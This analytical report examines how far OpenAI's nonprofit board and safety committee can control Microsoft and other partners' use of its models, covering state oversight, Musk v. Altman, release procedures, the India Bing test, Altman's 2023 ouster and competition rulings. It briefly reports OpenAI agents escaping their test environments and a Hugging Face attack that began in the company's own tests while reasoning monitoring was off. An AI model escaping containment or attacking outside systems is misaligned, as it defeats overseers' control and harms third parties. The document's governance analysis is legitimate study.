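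The memorandum makes some cases easier. If OpenAI failed to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, for example, California could ask the Superior Court in San Francisco to enforce that promise without having to show that anyone had acted disloyally. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. California's promise not to object to the recapitalisation depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts, so a serious omission could allow the state to object after all.

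California has used its investigative powers since the restructuring. Bracy reports that by July 22, 2026 the attorney general's office had answered a public records request from EyesOnOpenAI by confirming that it was investigating OpenAI. She does not describe the investigation's scope. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that the office later announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The two investigations may be separate, because Bracy mentioned the first only a day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

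Delaware has been less visible, though Jennings warned in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The two reviews by campaigners mention no lawsuit by either attorney general to enforce the 2025 agreements. After only one year, that is weak evidence of neglect, because investigations are slow and much of the oversight happens in private meetings.

Other authorities have narrower interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a congressional investigation, a letter from ten state attorneys general to the federal securities regulator about Altman's business dealings, and the Federal Trade Commission's demands to OpenAI for documents, sent on October 14, 2026. The Commission enforces consumer protection law, so it could punish OpenAI for misleading customers about safety, but it does not enforce a charity's mission.

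An investigation may still help with the licence, because an attorney general can demand documents that the public cannot see, perhaps including the full contract with Microsoft. If that contract gives OpenAI the right to suspend a dangerous model and the Foundation's directors fail to use that right, the attorney general could challenge their inaction.

### What Musk v. Altman decided

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated to it, claimed that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning it into a commercial enterprise. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that they had gained at his expense and should give the gains back. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach of trust.

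On May 18, 2026, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims against OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory because, in American law, a judge decides claims of this type. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's findings two days later. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, explains that jurors had to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form once they found a claim too late. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. They also did not decide the claim against Microsoft, which failed because it depended on the claim of breach.

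OpenAI therefore won the case without a ruling that its conversion was proper. The finding that Musk waited too long also does not decide what an attorney general could do, because neither state was a party. The claim against Microsoft failed, but a third party that knowingly helps a charity's managers betray its purpose can sometimes be liable, which would give the mission some legal force against a licensee. A plaintiff would first have to prove a breach by OpenAI, and then that Microsoft knew about it. Ordinary use of a valid licence would be unlikely to count as knowingly helping with a breach.

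Musk has said he intends to appeal. The day after the verdict, his lawyers asked the judge for a separate final judgment on these claims, which they needed to appeal while other parts of the case were still open. As of August 2026, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq.

The second phase of the case concerns competition. Musk and his AI company, xAI, allege that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed competitors through exclusive licensing, exclusive supply of computing power and restrictions on investors who wanted to back other laboratories. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims, citing the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for further argument instead of dismissing them. In July she appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute. OpenAI is countersuing Musk and xAI for unfair competition and for interfering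 with its business.

A court that upheld the competition claims could order the companies to change their contracts, but it would do so to protect rivals, and the companies have already dropped Microsoft's exclusivity.

### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public is on hold. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Wehner reported that OpenAI had not made a final decision on timing when it submitted its confidential draft to the securities regulator in June.

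A listing would not end the Foundation's power to appoint directors. That power would end only if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock or agreed to weaken it, and the attorneys general would hear about either step in advance. The Safety and Security Committee's approval right is less secure, because it rests on a contract between two organisations whose boards are nearly the same. California must promptly receive any material amendment to that contract, but the memorandum does not require the state's consent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the share rights and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

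Issuing new shares would reduce the Foundation's share of the votes, and so its power to block the removal of a director. If the new shares made up a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26 percent to 23.4 percent and Microsoft's from 27 percent to 24.3 percent. Together they could still block a removal, which would take two-thirds of the votes. A listing would also make it easier for Microsoft to sell its shares. If Microsoft sold, the other shareholders would need about 87 percent of the votes not held by the Foundation to remove a director against its wishes. That would be hard to organise among millions of small investors, many of whom never vote.

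Public investors would also have to accept directors who may sacrifice profits for safety. Bracy wants the securities regulator to delay the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI discloses the risks in full. She notes that the regulator has proposed lighter disclosure rules for companies with higher valuations. Her request is reasonable even for investors who don't care about the mission, because halting a major model could wipe out much of the company's revenue. Clear warnings would also help the directors, since investors who bought knowing about the arrangement would find it harder to complain later.

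Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, a listing would also let far more shareholders sue over the company's duty to balance its public benefit against profit. Shareholders in an unlisted company must together hold at least 2 percent of its shares to bring such a case, a stake worth $25 billion at OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. Once a company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million of shares is enough. A small group of investors who cared about the mission could then take the Group's directors to court. But Delaware gives directors wide discretion in striking the balance, and a court order against them would not cover the copies on Microsoft's computers.

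## Stopping a release

The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release is the board's best chance of controlling how a partner uses a powerful system, because OpenAI can withhold a model from Microsoft more easily than it can recall one. This works only if the committee learns of a danger before Microsoft has the model, or if Microsoft is willing to wait for approval.

### From a finished model to Microsoft's product

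A new OpenAI model goes through several decisions before Microsoft's customers can use it:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model for dangerous abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company, assesses the risks and the safeguards and makes a recommendation.
2. OpenAI's executives decide whether to release the model.
3. The Safety and Security Committee reviews major releases and can delay or halt them.
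4. OpenAI gives Microsoft the weights, or access to a service that runs them.
5. Microsoft tests the model inside its own product and decides whether to launch it.

The advisory group has no veto. It makes "recommendations to leadership", according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). When OpenAI announced the group in December 2023, it planned to send the group's reports to executives and the board at the same time. ETV Bharat reported that the executives would decide and the board could reverse their decision.

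The committee's present right to approve releases is stronger than a right to reverse the executives' decisions. If executives approve a model on Monday and launch it on Tuesday, directors who can only reverse the decision have a day to read the reports, meet and vote. If the committee must approve the release, the executives have to wait for its decision, however long that takes.

The companies have not announced when Microsoft's right to deploy a new model begins. It could begin when OpenAI finishes training, when the committee approves the release or when OpenAI launches the model itself. Microsoft could also receive the model before OpenAI launches it, and has good reason to ask for an early copy because it needs time to build the model into its products. If Microsoft gets a copy before the committee finishes its review, the committee can still forbid the launch, but it has to rely on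 Microsoft to obey.

### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once reviewed models through a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they established in 2021, according to an account Microsoft wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies agreed on levels of capability above which a model needed the board's review before its first release or its use in further products. For each review, staff documented the risks they had found and how they had tested for them, sometimes with outside evaluators. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model as part of a finished product.

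This board was separate from the nonprofit's board of directors. It gave OpenAI a say over Microsoft's launches, which the nonprofit's powers under company law did not. But its members presumably represented the two companies' managements, and an OpenAI manager who voted to approve a launch had no duty to put the mission first. The procedure could therefore have worked perfectly without giving the nonprofit's directors any control.

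Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, told the New York Times that safety procedures such as the joint board rarely seemed to slow anything down. He said that in one case Microsoft had not waited for the board.

### The India test

Roose (2024) reported that Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint board's approval first. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the new version more widely.

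Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this. He said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. After the article appeared, Shaw said that Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of GPT-4 (a flight is a trial of a feature on some of a product's users). He added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. A syndicated copy of the article in NZ Herald contains only the initial denial.

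Microsoft's admission establishes that it used an early GPT-4 on the public without prior review. The admission is strong evidence because it went against the company's interest and contradicted its earlier statement. Shaw's statement did not cover the reports of strange behaviour or the board's response to them. Both accounts come from Kokotajlo, who was repeating what others had told him, though there is some independent support for the strange behaviour. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that Microsoft had publicly tested its Bing chatbot there in November 2022, with problems like those that embarrassed the company after the February launch. It is unclear whether this test was the "small flight" that Shaw described.

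Shaw's mention of a predecessor leaves some doubt about which body should have reviewed the test. But Microsoft had told the British government that the joint process dated from 2021. If that is right, the companies already had a procedure in 2022 and Microsoft did not follow it.

The test also shows that Microsoft could run an early version of GPT-4 months before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. If OpenAI's directors had voted in December 2022 to halt the release, Microsoft would already have had the model.

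OpenAI's directors could not hold such a vote because they did not know about the test. Altman had not told them, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. In the winter of 2022 he also told the board that the joint committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Tasha McCauley, then a director, gave similar testimony in Musk's lawsuit, although Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* describes the three as variants of ChatGPT. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. McCauley had an interest in defending her vote to dismiss Altman, but Murati supported his return.

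The test became one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the model tested in India had not posed a large risk, but that the company needed reliable habits before its technology became more powerful. Her concern seems right, because skipping the review of a weak model does little damage but gives reason to doubt that the same people will wait when a launch is worth much more.

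The India test exposed a failure to share information. The joint board did not know about the test in time to review it, and the directors learned of it even later. The test does not show that Microsoft can defy OpenAI, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have ordered Microsoft to stop, and the joint board approved the test afterwards. Skipping the review may not have broken a contract, since the joint board may have been an informal arrangement between managers.

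Bing's wider launch followed a similar pattern. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft launched it anyway. If Shaw was right that a safety board had approved the early 2023 release, Microsoft ignored OpenAI's advice but did not override a refusal.

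### Whether the joint board still exists

The joint board was apparently still part of OpenAI's plans in August 2024. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, wrote to Altman that month and quoted OpenAI as indicating that a Deployment Safety Board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold." They asked what the threshold was, who could veto a release and whether OpenAI had changed its procedure after the India test. They called it OpenAI's safety board, which leaves out Microsoft's part in it.

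Microsoft now describes its own "central pre-release oversight process" in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which covers 2025 and 2026. That process may have replaced the joint board or may operate alongside it, as Microsoft's separate product review did in 2023. If the joint board no longer exists, OpenAI has lost a formal way to object to a Microsoft launch, unless the full contract provides another.

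### The delays and pauses of 2026

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that it had "sort of formally requested" the two delays, so it is unclear whether it ordered them. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that he reported no pushback. The committee had also delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review, which Kolter said had happened many times.

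The informal delays may be the better sign of control. A committee that puts off approval until it understands a model corrects the weakness that let executives run OpenAI in 2023, when the directors knew too little to overrule them. But Kolter did not give the details of any delay, and holding back a minor model for a week would be much weaker evidence of control than holding back the company's main product for three months. His testimony also does not establish whether Microsoft had any of these models when the committee acted.

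After its agents escaped from their test environments in 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its most capable models. As Astra approached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation. It announced on August 18 that it would slow its training while it adopted new safeguards, and it restarted its largest training run on August 28. The Associated Press reported another pause in September.

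OpenAI announced the August measures as a company, though it also said that the committee would oversee its investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to Not For Private Gain. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's management will accept delays for safety, but weaker evidence that the board can require them.

A pause in training also requires very little of Microsoft. It may receive its next model later, but it can keep selling the ones it has. Unless the licence sets delivery dates, OpenAI can train more slowly without Microsoft's permission. These pauses could all have gone as planned even if the board had no power over a partner.

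OpenAI's written rules give the committee limited help. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for judging when a model is safe to release, OpenAI should stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. The framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it did not specify the safeguards a critical model needs, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then designated Astra critical without having updated the framework. Not For Private Gain fairly complains that OpenAI was improvising. Without a fixed standard, a committee can still refuse a release, but executives can more easily argue that whatever safeguards they have built are enough.

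In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the Californian law SB 53 and a European code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this policy. But the policy does not include the promise to stop development at a critical level, so enforcing that promise falls mainly to OpenAI's own executives and the committee. Not For Private Gain notes claims that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

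### Astra on other companies' clouds

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 with limits on access. It also sells the model through Azure and Amazon's cloud, so the value of its safeguards depends partly on whether they apply there too.

Some safeguards are in the model's weights. If OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse to help with cyberattacks, an unmodified copy will tend to refuse no matter whose computers it runs on. Further training by Microsoft could weaken those refusals, even by accident.

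Other safeguards belong to the service that runs the model. OpenAI's safety teams monitor how customers use its platform and act against those who break its rules. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it built content filtering into its Azure service for OpenAI's models. A bank using Astra through Azure may therefore have Microsoft's filters and staff between it and the model. On Amazon's cloud, OpenAI can run its own filters and monitoring if it operates the service, but it has to rely on Amazon's if Amazon does.

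Limits on who may buy access also depend on the host. If OpenAI approves each customer but Microsoft applies a looser test, someone OpenAI has rejected can try Azure. The weakest host therefore largely sets the level of protection against a determined attacker. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's filters stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and another host's stopped 90, an attacker would get ten times as many requests through by using the other host.

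OpenAI could solve this by making equal safeguards a condition of handing over the model. The committee could refuse approval until Microsoft and Amazon agreed to them. The phrase "appropriate safety guardrails" in the October 2025 agreement, if it still applies, might give OpenAI a contractual basis for the demand. After the handover, OpenAI would have to ask Microsoft to accept a new restriction on a product Microsoft was already selling.

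Before Astra's launch, OpenAI listed safeguards that included isolated testing, limits on network and tool access, extra monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. Most of these control how OpenAI itself tests and runs the model. Encryption at OpenAI would not stop a thief who could copy the weights from a partner with weaker security, so the committee would also need to ask how the partner stores them.

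### Why waiting works better than recalling

The board has the most control over a partner before OpenAI hands over the model. No customers depend on the model and the partner has no copies to delete, so the committee can stop all use of it, compared with only 30 percent in the earlier hypothetical example. The October 2025 terms seem to add a legal advantage, because they counted internal models as research IP. On that reading, OpenAI can keep a dangerous model from Microsoft's customers by never making it a product.

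Microsoft also had rights to research IP, so this advantage was weak until April 2026, when OpenAI said it would limit transfers to what Microsoft's products needed. If an internal model counts as research IP and no Microsoft product needs it, OpenAI now has a good argument for withholding it from Microsoft.

The argument is harder to make for a model that OpenAI intended to sell. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI had planned to release the model, so Microsoft could argue that it was never "meant only" for internal use and that Microsoft's licence already covered it. OpenAI could reply that Microsoft may use a model only once it is a product, and that a model OpenAI has decided not to release is not a product. The published terms support either argument. If Microsoft's argument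 is right, OpenAI's lawyers have a reason to classify a risky model as research before the company announces any plan to sell it.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that someone at OpenAI was willing to delay a valuable product. It is evidence of the board's control only if the directors or the committee made the decision, or if executives made it because they expected the committee to refuse. The decision bound Microsoft only if Microsoft had no copy of the model or could not use its copy without OpenAI's consent.

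Delaying a release also costs money. If a new model would bring OpenAI an extra $1 billion in sales a month and the committee holds it back for three months, OpenAI loses $3 billion in sales. Microsoft loses its 20 percent share, or $600 million, plus anything it could have earned by selling the model itself. It might recover some of that share later, because OpenAI's payments are capped and later sales could still bring them up to the cap. The committee must ignore shareholders' losses when it decides about safety, but the executives who prepare its information know how much each week of delay costs.

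Because of those costs, OpenAI would probably accept a short delay much more readily than a permanent refusal. After a month's delay, it would have lost a month of sales but could still sell the model. If the committee refused indefinitely, OpenAI would have paid to train a model it could not sell, and a rival might release something similar anyway. The two formal requests that Kolter described were for delays, so they provide little evidence about whether the company would accept a permanent refusal.

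Withholding a model from the partner also does not reduce the risks inside the laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own tests, and the company had not turned on its monitoring of the agents' reasoning for them. A committee that focused on launches could have blocked every release to Microsoft and still missed that attack.

### Control that nobody has contested

Those who think the board's control works can reasonably cite these events. The committee asked for delays and got them without resistance, and OpenAI slowed its most valuable work while rivals kept going. The visible cases may also understate the committee's influence. If executives expect the committee to reject an unsafe model, they will fix the model before proposing a launch, leaving nothing to veto.

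The main objection is that OpenAI is not known to have imposed any of these holds on an unwilling partner. The pauses concerned training and testing inside OpenAI, and Kolter reported no resistance to the committee's delays. In the India test, the one documented case of a partner going ahead without approval, the safety board approved the test afterwards.

The objection is sound, but it shows only that the board's control over a partner is untested. Microsoft may not have wanted to sell a model that OpenAI's own researchers considered unsafe, in which case there was no dispute. It would be much better evidence of control if OpenAI refused to hand over a model that Microsoft had asked for. It would be better still if OpenAI told Microsoft to take a model off Azure and Microsoft complied despite wanting to keep selling it.

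## Money, computers and staff as sources of the partner's power

Microsoft had no vote on the OpenAI nonprofit's board in November 2023, yet it helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in less than five days, mainly by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. A partner can also put pressure on a board through money and computers that the laboratory cannot easily replace, or by withholding consent that a contract requires.

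### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

At the start of November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI, and Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outsiders. Sutskever and the three outsiders decided to dismiss Altman. On the evening of November 16 they told chief technology officer Mira Murati, their choice as his interim replacement, of the decision.

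At noon the next day, a Friday, the directors told Altman he was fired and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati had called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, only 10 to 15 minutes before that, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers.

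On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft put the cost of taking on OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity (shares OpenAI had promised them but they had not yet earned). *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion, which Nadella acknowledged in court.

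By Sunday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new research laboratory there. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, according to press reports at the time. On Tuesday morning Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly confirmed that the company would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to come.

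OpenAI announced Altman's return that evening. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. The old directors won two concessions from Altman, who accepted an investigation into his dismissal and returned without a board seat, which he did not regain until March 2024.

### Whether Microsoft could have carried on alone

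During the crisis, Nadella told the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023), "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft's customers would have no reason to worry, because Microsoft could keep developing the technology and serving the existing products. He described Microsoft's engineers as "below them, above them, around them", building the infrastructure and tuning the software on which OpenAI's models ran.

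If Nadella was right, the licence had weakened the board's last resort, which was to destroy the company. One director had argued that doing so could be consistent with the mission. But if Microsoft had the rights, the computers and most of the staff, work on OpenAI's technology would have continued at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to the mission.

Nadella's claim about the rights was largely sound, since Microsoft's licence at the time excluded AGI but covered most of what OpenAI had already built. His claim about capability was weaker. Microsoft would hardly have planned to spend $25 billion on OpenAI's staff if it already had equally good people. Nadella also needed to reassure customers that week. According to GeekWire, he testified at trial in May 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" because it could not build separate supercomputers for OpenAI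 and its own researchers.

Microsoft could probably have kept its existing products running on its own, but it needed many of OpenAI's researchers to build competitive successors. The value of Microsoft's rights therefore depended on where the staff worked, and by Monday most of them were threatening to join Microsoft.

### Microsoft's part in choosing the directors

On the Tuesday, Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of possible directors. Musk's lawyers first filed a version of the messages with most of the names hidden. A later version, described by GeekWire, shows that Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Scott also suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections with Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's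 competitors in AI.

Those objections did not concern whether either candidate would protect OpenAI's mission. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure "that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

GeekWire describes the messages as close to a "shadow veto". The description fits the two rejected candidates, though either might have failed to get a seat anyway. But Microsoft did not always get its way. Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky, but Summers joined the board that night. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella suggested, did not join the board until later.

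Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his advice. Atkins reports that Nadella also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. According to California Insider, Taylor said that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. Both men are right about the formal procedure, but Altman was negotiating his own return and had good reason to avoid directors whom his largest investor disliked. At one point he asked Microsoft's executives whether they could "live with" the proposed board.

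The best independent evidence is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It drew on internal documents from both companies, whereas Musk's lawyers had chosen their exhibits to support his case. The CMA found that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events" and that its role in the make-up of the new board was "not decisive". Altman's dismissal itself had no connection with Microsoft, but the CMA also concluded that he might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. The jury in Musk's case did not settle the matter, because it found that he had brought his claims too late.

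Microsoft gained little formal power from the crisis. Nadella told Bloomberg on the Monday that "surprises are bad," and Jones (2023) took his remarks as a signal that Microsoft would play a bigger role in OpenAI's governance. Microsoft received the right to a non-voting observer that December and gave it up the following July. According to the CMA, the 2019 and 2021 agreements had let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped the right. One Microsoft director could not have outvoted the four who dismissed Altman, but would probably have learned of the plan sooner.

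### Loyalty, equity and a poor explanation

Microsoft's offer was only one reason the board lost. Staff began resigning on the Friday night, two days before Microsoft announced that it would hire anyone. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would leave. That loyalty did not depend on Microsoft, and some might have followed Altman to any company he chose.

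The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so even employees with no opinion of him could have a financial reason to want him back.

Equity alone would have been a weak reason to resign, because people who leave usually lose their unvested shares. Suppose an engineer had $1 million of unvested shares and expected them to lose half their value without Altman. She would lose $500,000 by staying but the whole million by resigning, so she would complain but stay. If she expected Microsoft to replace the full $1 million, resigning would cost her nothing. Microsoft's offer therefore made the angry staff's threat to leave credible.

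Other companies could also have hired OpenAI's researchers. Nadella testified that the worst outcome for Microsoft would have been if they had joined competitors. But at another company they would have had to start again without OpenAI's models, which Microsoft already had a licence to use. Microsoft could also have hired almost everyone at once, which would have kept teams together and spared each person a job search.

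The board weakened its own position by explaining so little. Its statement accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples. Nadella testified that he never received a more specific reason, and The American Bazaar reports that he supposed there were "some jealousies or communications" problems. Toner and McCauley described their concerns in The Economist in May 2024, six months after the dismissal. When the directors dismissed Altman, they knew that he had kept Microsoft's unapproved test in India from them. If they had told the staff this on the Friday, some might have hesitated to sign a letter calling for his return.

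The board might have kept more of the staff, even with Microsoft's offer open, if it had lined up a permanent successor, guaranteed the share sale and published its reasons. The dismissal might also have succeeded, despite the poor preparation, if the staff had had nowhere to go together. The evidence supports the CMA's view that several causes combined, but it is not enough to determine how much of the result was due to Microsoft.

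Microsoft is not known to have threatened to cut off OpenAI's money or computers that week. The CMA describes no such threat in its published account, although it blacked out parts of the decision to protect business secrets. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that a partner can defeat a board by offering the staff jobs, but it did not test the partner's power as a supplier.

### Money and consent in ordinary times

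Microsoft's money had influenced OpenAI's plans well before the crisis. Murati wrote in notes at the time that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most in 2022 was to reach $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman told her Microsoft's continued investment depended on it. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales to businesses. Nobody overruled the board, which may never have discussed the target, but OpenAI had more customers to lose by the time the board had to make hard decisions about its models.

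OpenAI also tried to please its investor. In negotiations in February 2021, Altman told Microsoft that he was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet" (the draft outline of the deal) and that he wanted to make Microsoft a lot of money quickly.

Microsoft also had a contractual veto. According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019, OpenAI's for-profit business could not make certain "Major Decisions", including changes to its structure, mergers and payments to investors, without the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it could block any of them. The CMA accurately describes such rights as typical investor protections, since an investor putting a billion dollars into a company would want a say before it merges or dissolves.

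The veto became much more valuable when OpenAI wanted to restructure. A Microsoft executive, Michael Wetter, testified that the veto covered the conversion to a public benefit corporation, although he said that Microsoft had "zero voting rights". In October 2024 OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position over the restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA redacted the subject of that influence, but added that the way Microsoft may have used its right was consistent with a high degree of influence.

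OpenAI's complaint to the CMA makes it more plausible that Microsoft traded its consent to the restructuring for the better licence terms of October 2025. The complaint is weak evidence, because OpenAI was negotiating at the time and stood to gain if regulators took its side.

### What the competition authorities found

British law distinguishes three levels of control over a company. Material influence is the ability to significantly affect the company's policy. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice. Full legal control usually comes from holding most of the votes. The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023 to find out whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control.

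Microsoft acknowledged having had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even that, and stressed that it alone decided which models to build and how to divide its resources between research, safety and products. In September 2024 OpenAI changed its position and described Microsoft's hold over five inputs it called critical. The CMA removed the names of all five from the published decision.

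The CMA looked at investment, computing power and intellectual property. It found that control over OpenAI's computing supply gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure". Microsoft's contractual rights mattered too. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a planned collaboration with another software developer, whose product competed with one of Microsoft's, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, but Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

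OpenAI also showed signs of independence from Microsoft. In August 2023 it launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses, aimed at Microsoft's own customers. In October 2024 it raised money from Thrive, SoftBank, Nvidia, Microsoft and others, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity for most purposes but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply.

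The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The CMA relied particularly on recent changes to OpenAI's computing supply, so the decision might have been closer before those changes. It had no power to take the case further, because too much time had passed since 2019 for it to review how Microsoft first acquired its influence. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

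Supporters of OpenAI's structure can fairly cite this as evidence that the nonprofit was not simply a front for Microsoft. It answers only part of the question about AGI, because the CMA asked whether Microsoft determined what OpenAI did in the market, not whether OpenAI's board could determine what Microsoft did with a model. A partner can also defeat a laboratory's board in one dispute without having general control over the laboratory.

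*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff did not determine whether anyone had broken the law, and they often did not say which partnership they were describing. They found that the cloud companies had acquired consultation, control or exclusivity rights to varying degrees. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one, possibly the same one, in effect barred the AI developer from releasing a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud.

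A laboratory might want to release a risky model in stages, first on its own service, where it can watch how people use the model and switch it off. If its contract requires the partner's cloud to have the model at the same time or earlier, the laboratory has to give up that precaution or delay the launch everywhere, which could matter a great deal to a safety committee. OpenAI may face a similar difficulty because it now has to ship its products first on Azure in most cases, though it can still delay the launch.

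The FTC's staff also described what they called circular spending, in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that commits to spending much of the money on the investor's cloud. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that the risk was limited, because it could resell or use the computers itself if the developer ran out of money. A developer that loses the computers may wait months for others and may have to adapt its software to different chips, so the cloud company can probably hold out longer in a dispute.

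OpenAI was once less tied to a single supplier. In 2016 it moved its research from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's after Altman negotiated $50 million of donated computing. When Microsoft refused to supply a much larger project in 2017, OpenAI took the work to Google.

### How much OpenAI depends on Microsoft now

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, about 21 times the $11.9 billion that Microsoft had paid into OpenAI by June 2026. After that, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI ran at $10 billion a quarter. At that rate, OpenAI would need more than six years to meet the commitment, even if all of that revenue counted towards it.

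A commitment of this size makes it harder for the board to stop a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI sells $60 billion of services a year and owes its suppliers $50 billion however much it sells. If the board withdraws a model that brings in a fifth of sales, revenue falls by $12 billion, and a surplus of $10 billion becomes a shortfall of $2 billion. If OpenAI paid only for the computers it used, its bill might also fall by a fifth, to $40 billion, leaving a surplus of $8 billion.

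Directors who must consider only the mission when deciding on safety could accept the shortfall. But someone would have to cover it, probably the same investors and suppliers who wanted the model back on sale. OpenAI may also have more freedom than the example allows, since it could use the idle computers for research or another product. The companies have not published how OpenAI must spread its purchases over the years, so outsiders cannot tell how soon a drop in sales would hurt OpenAI.

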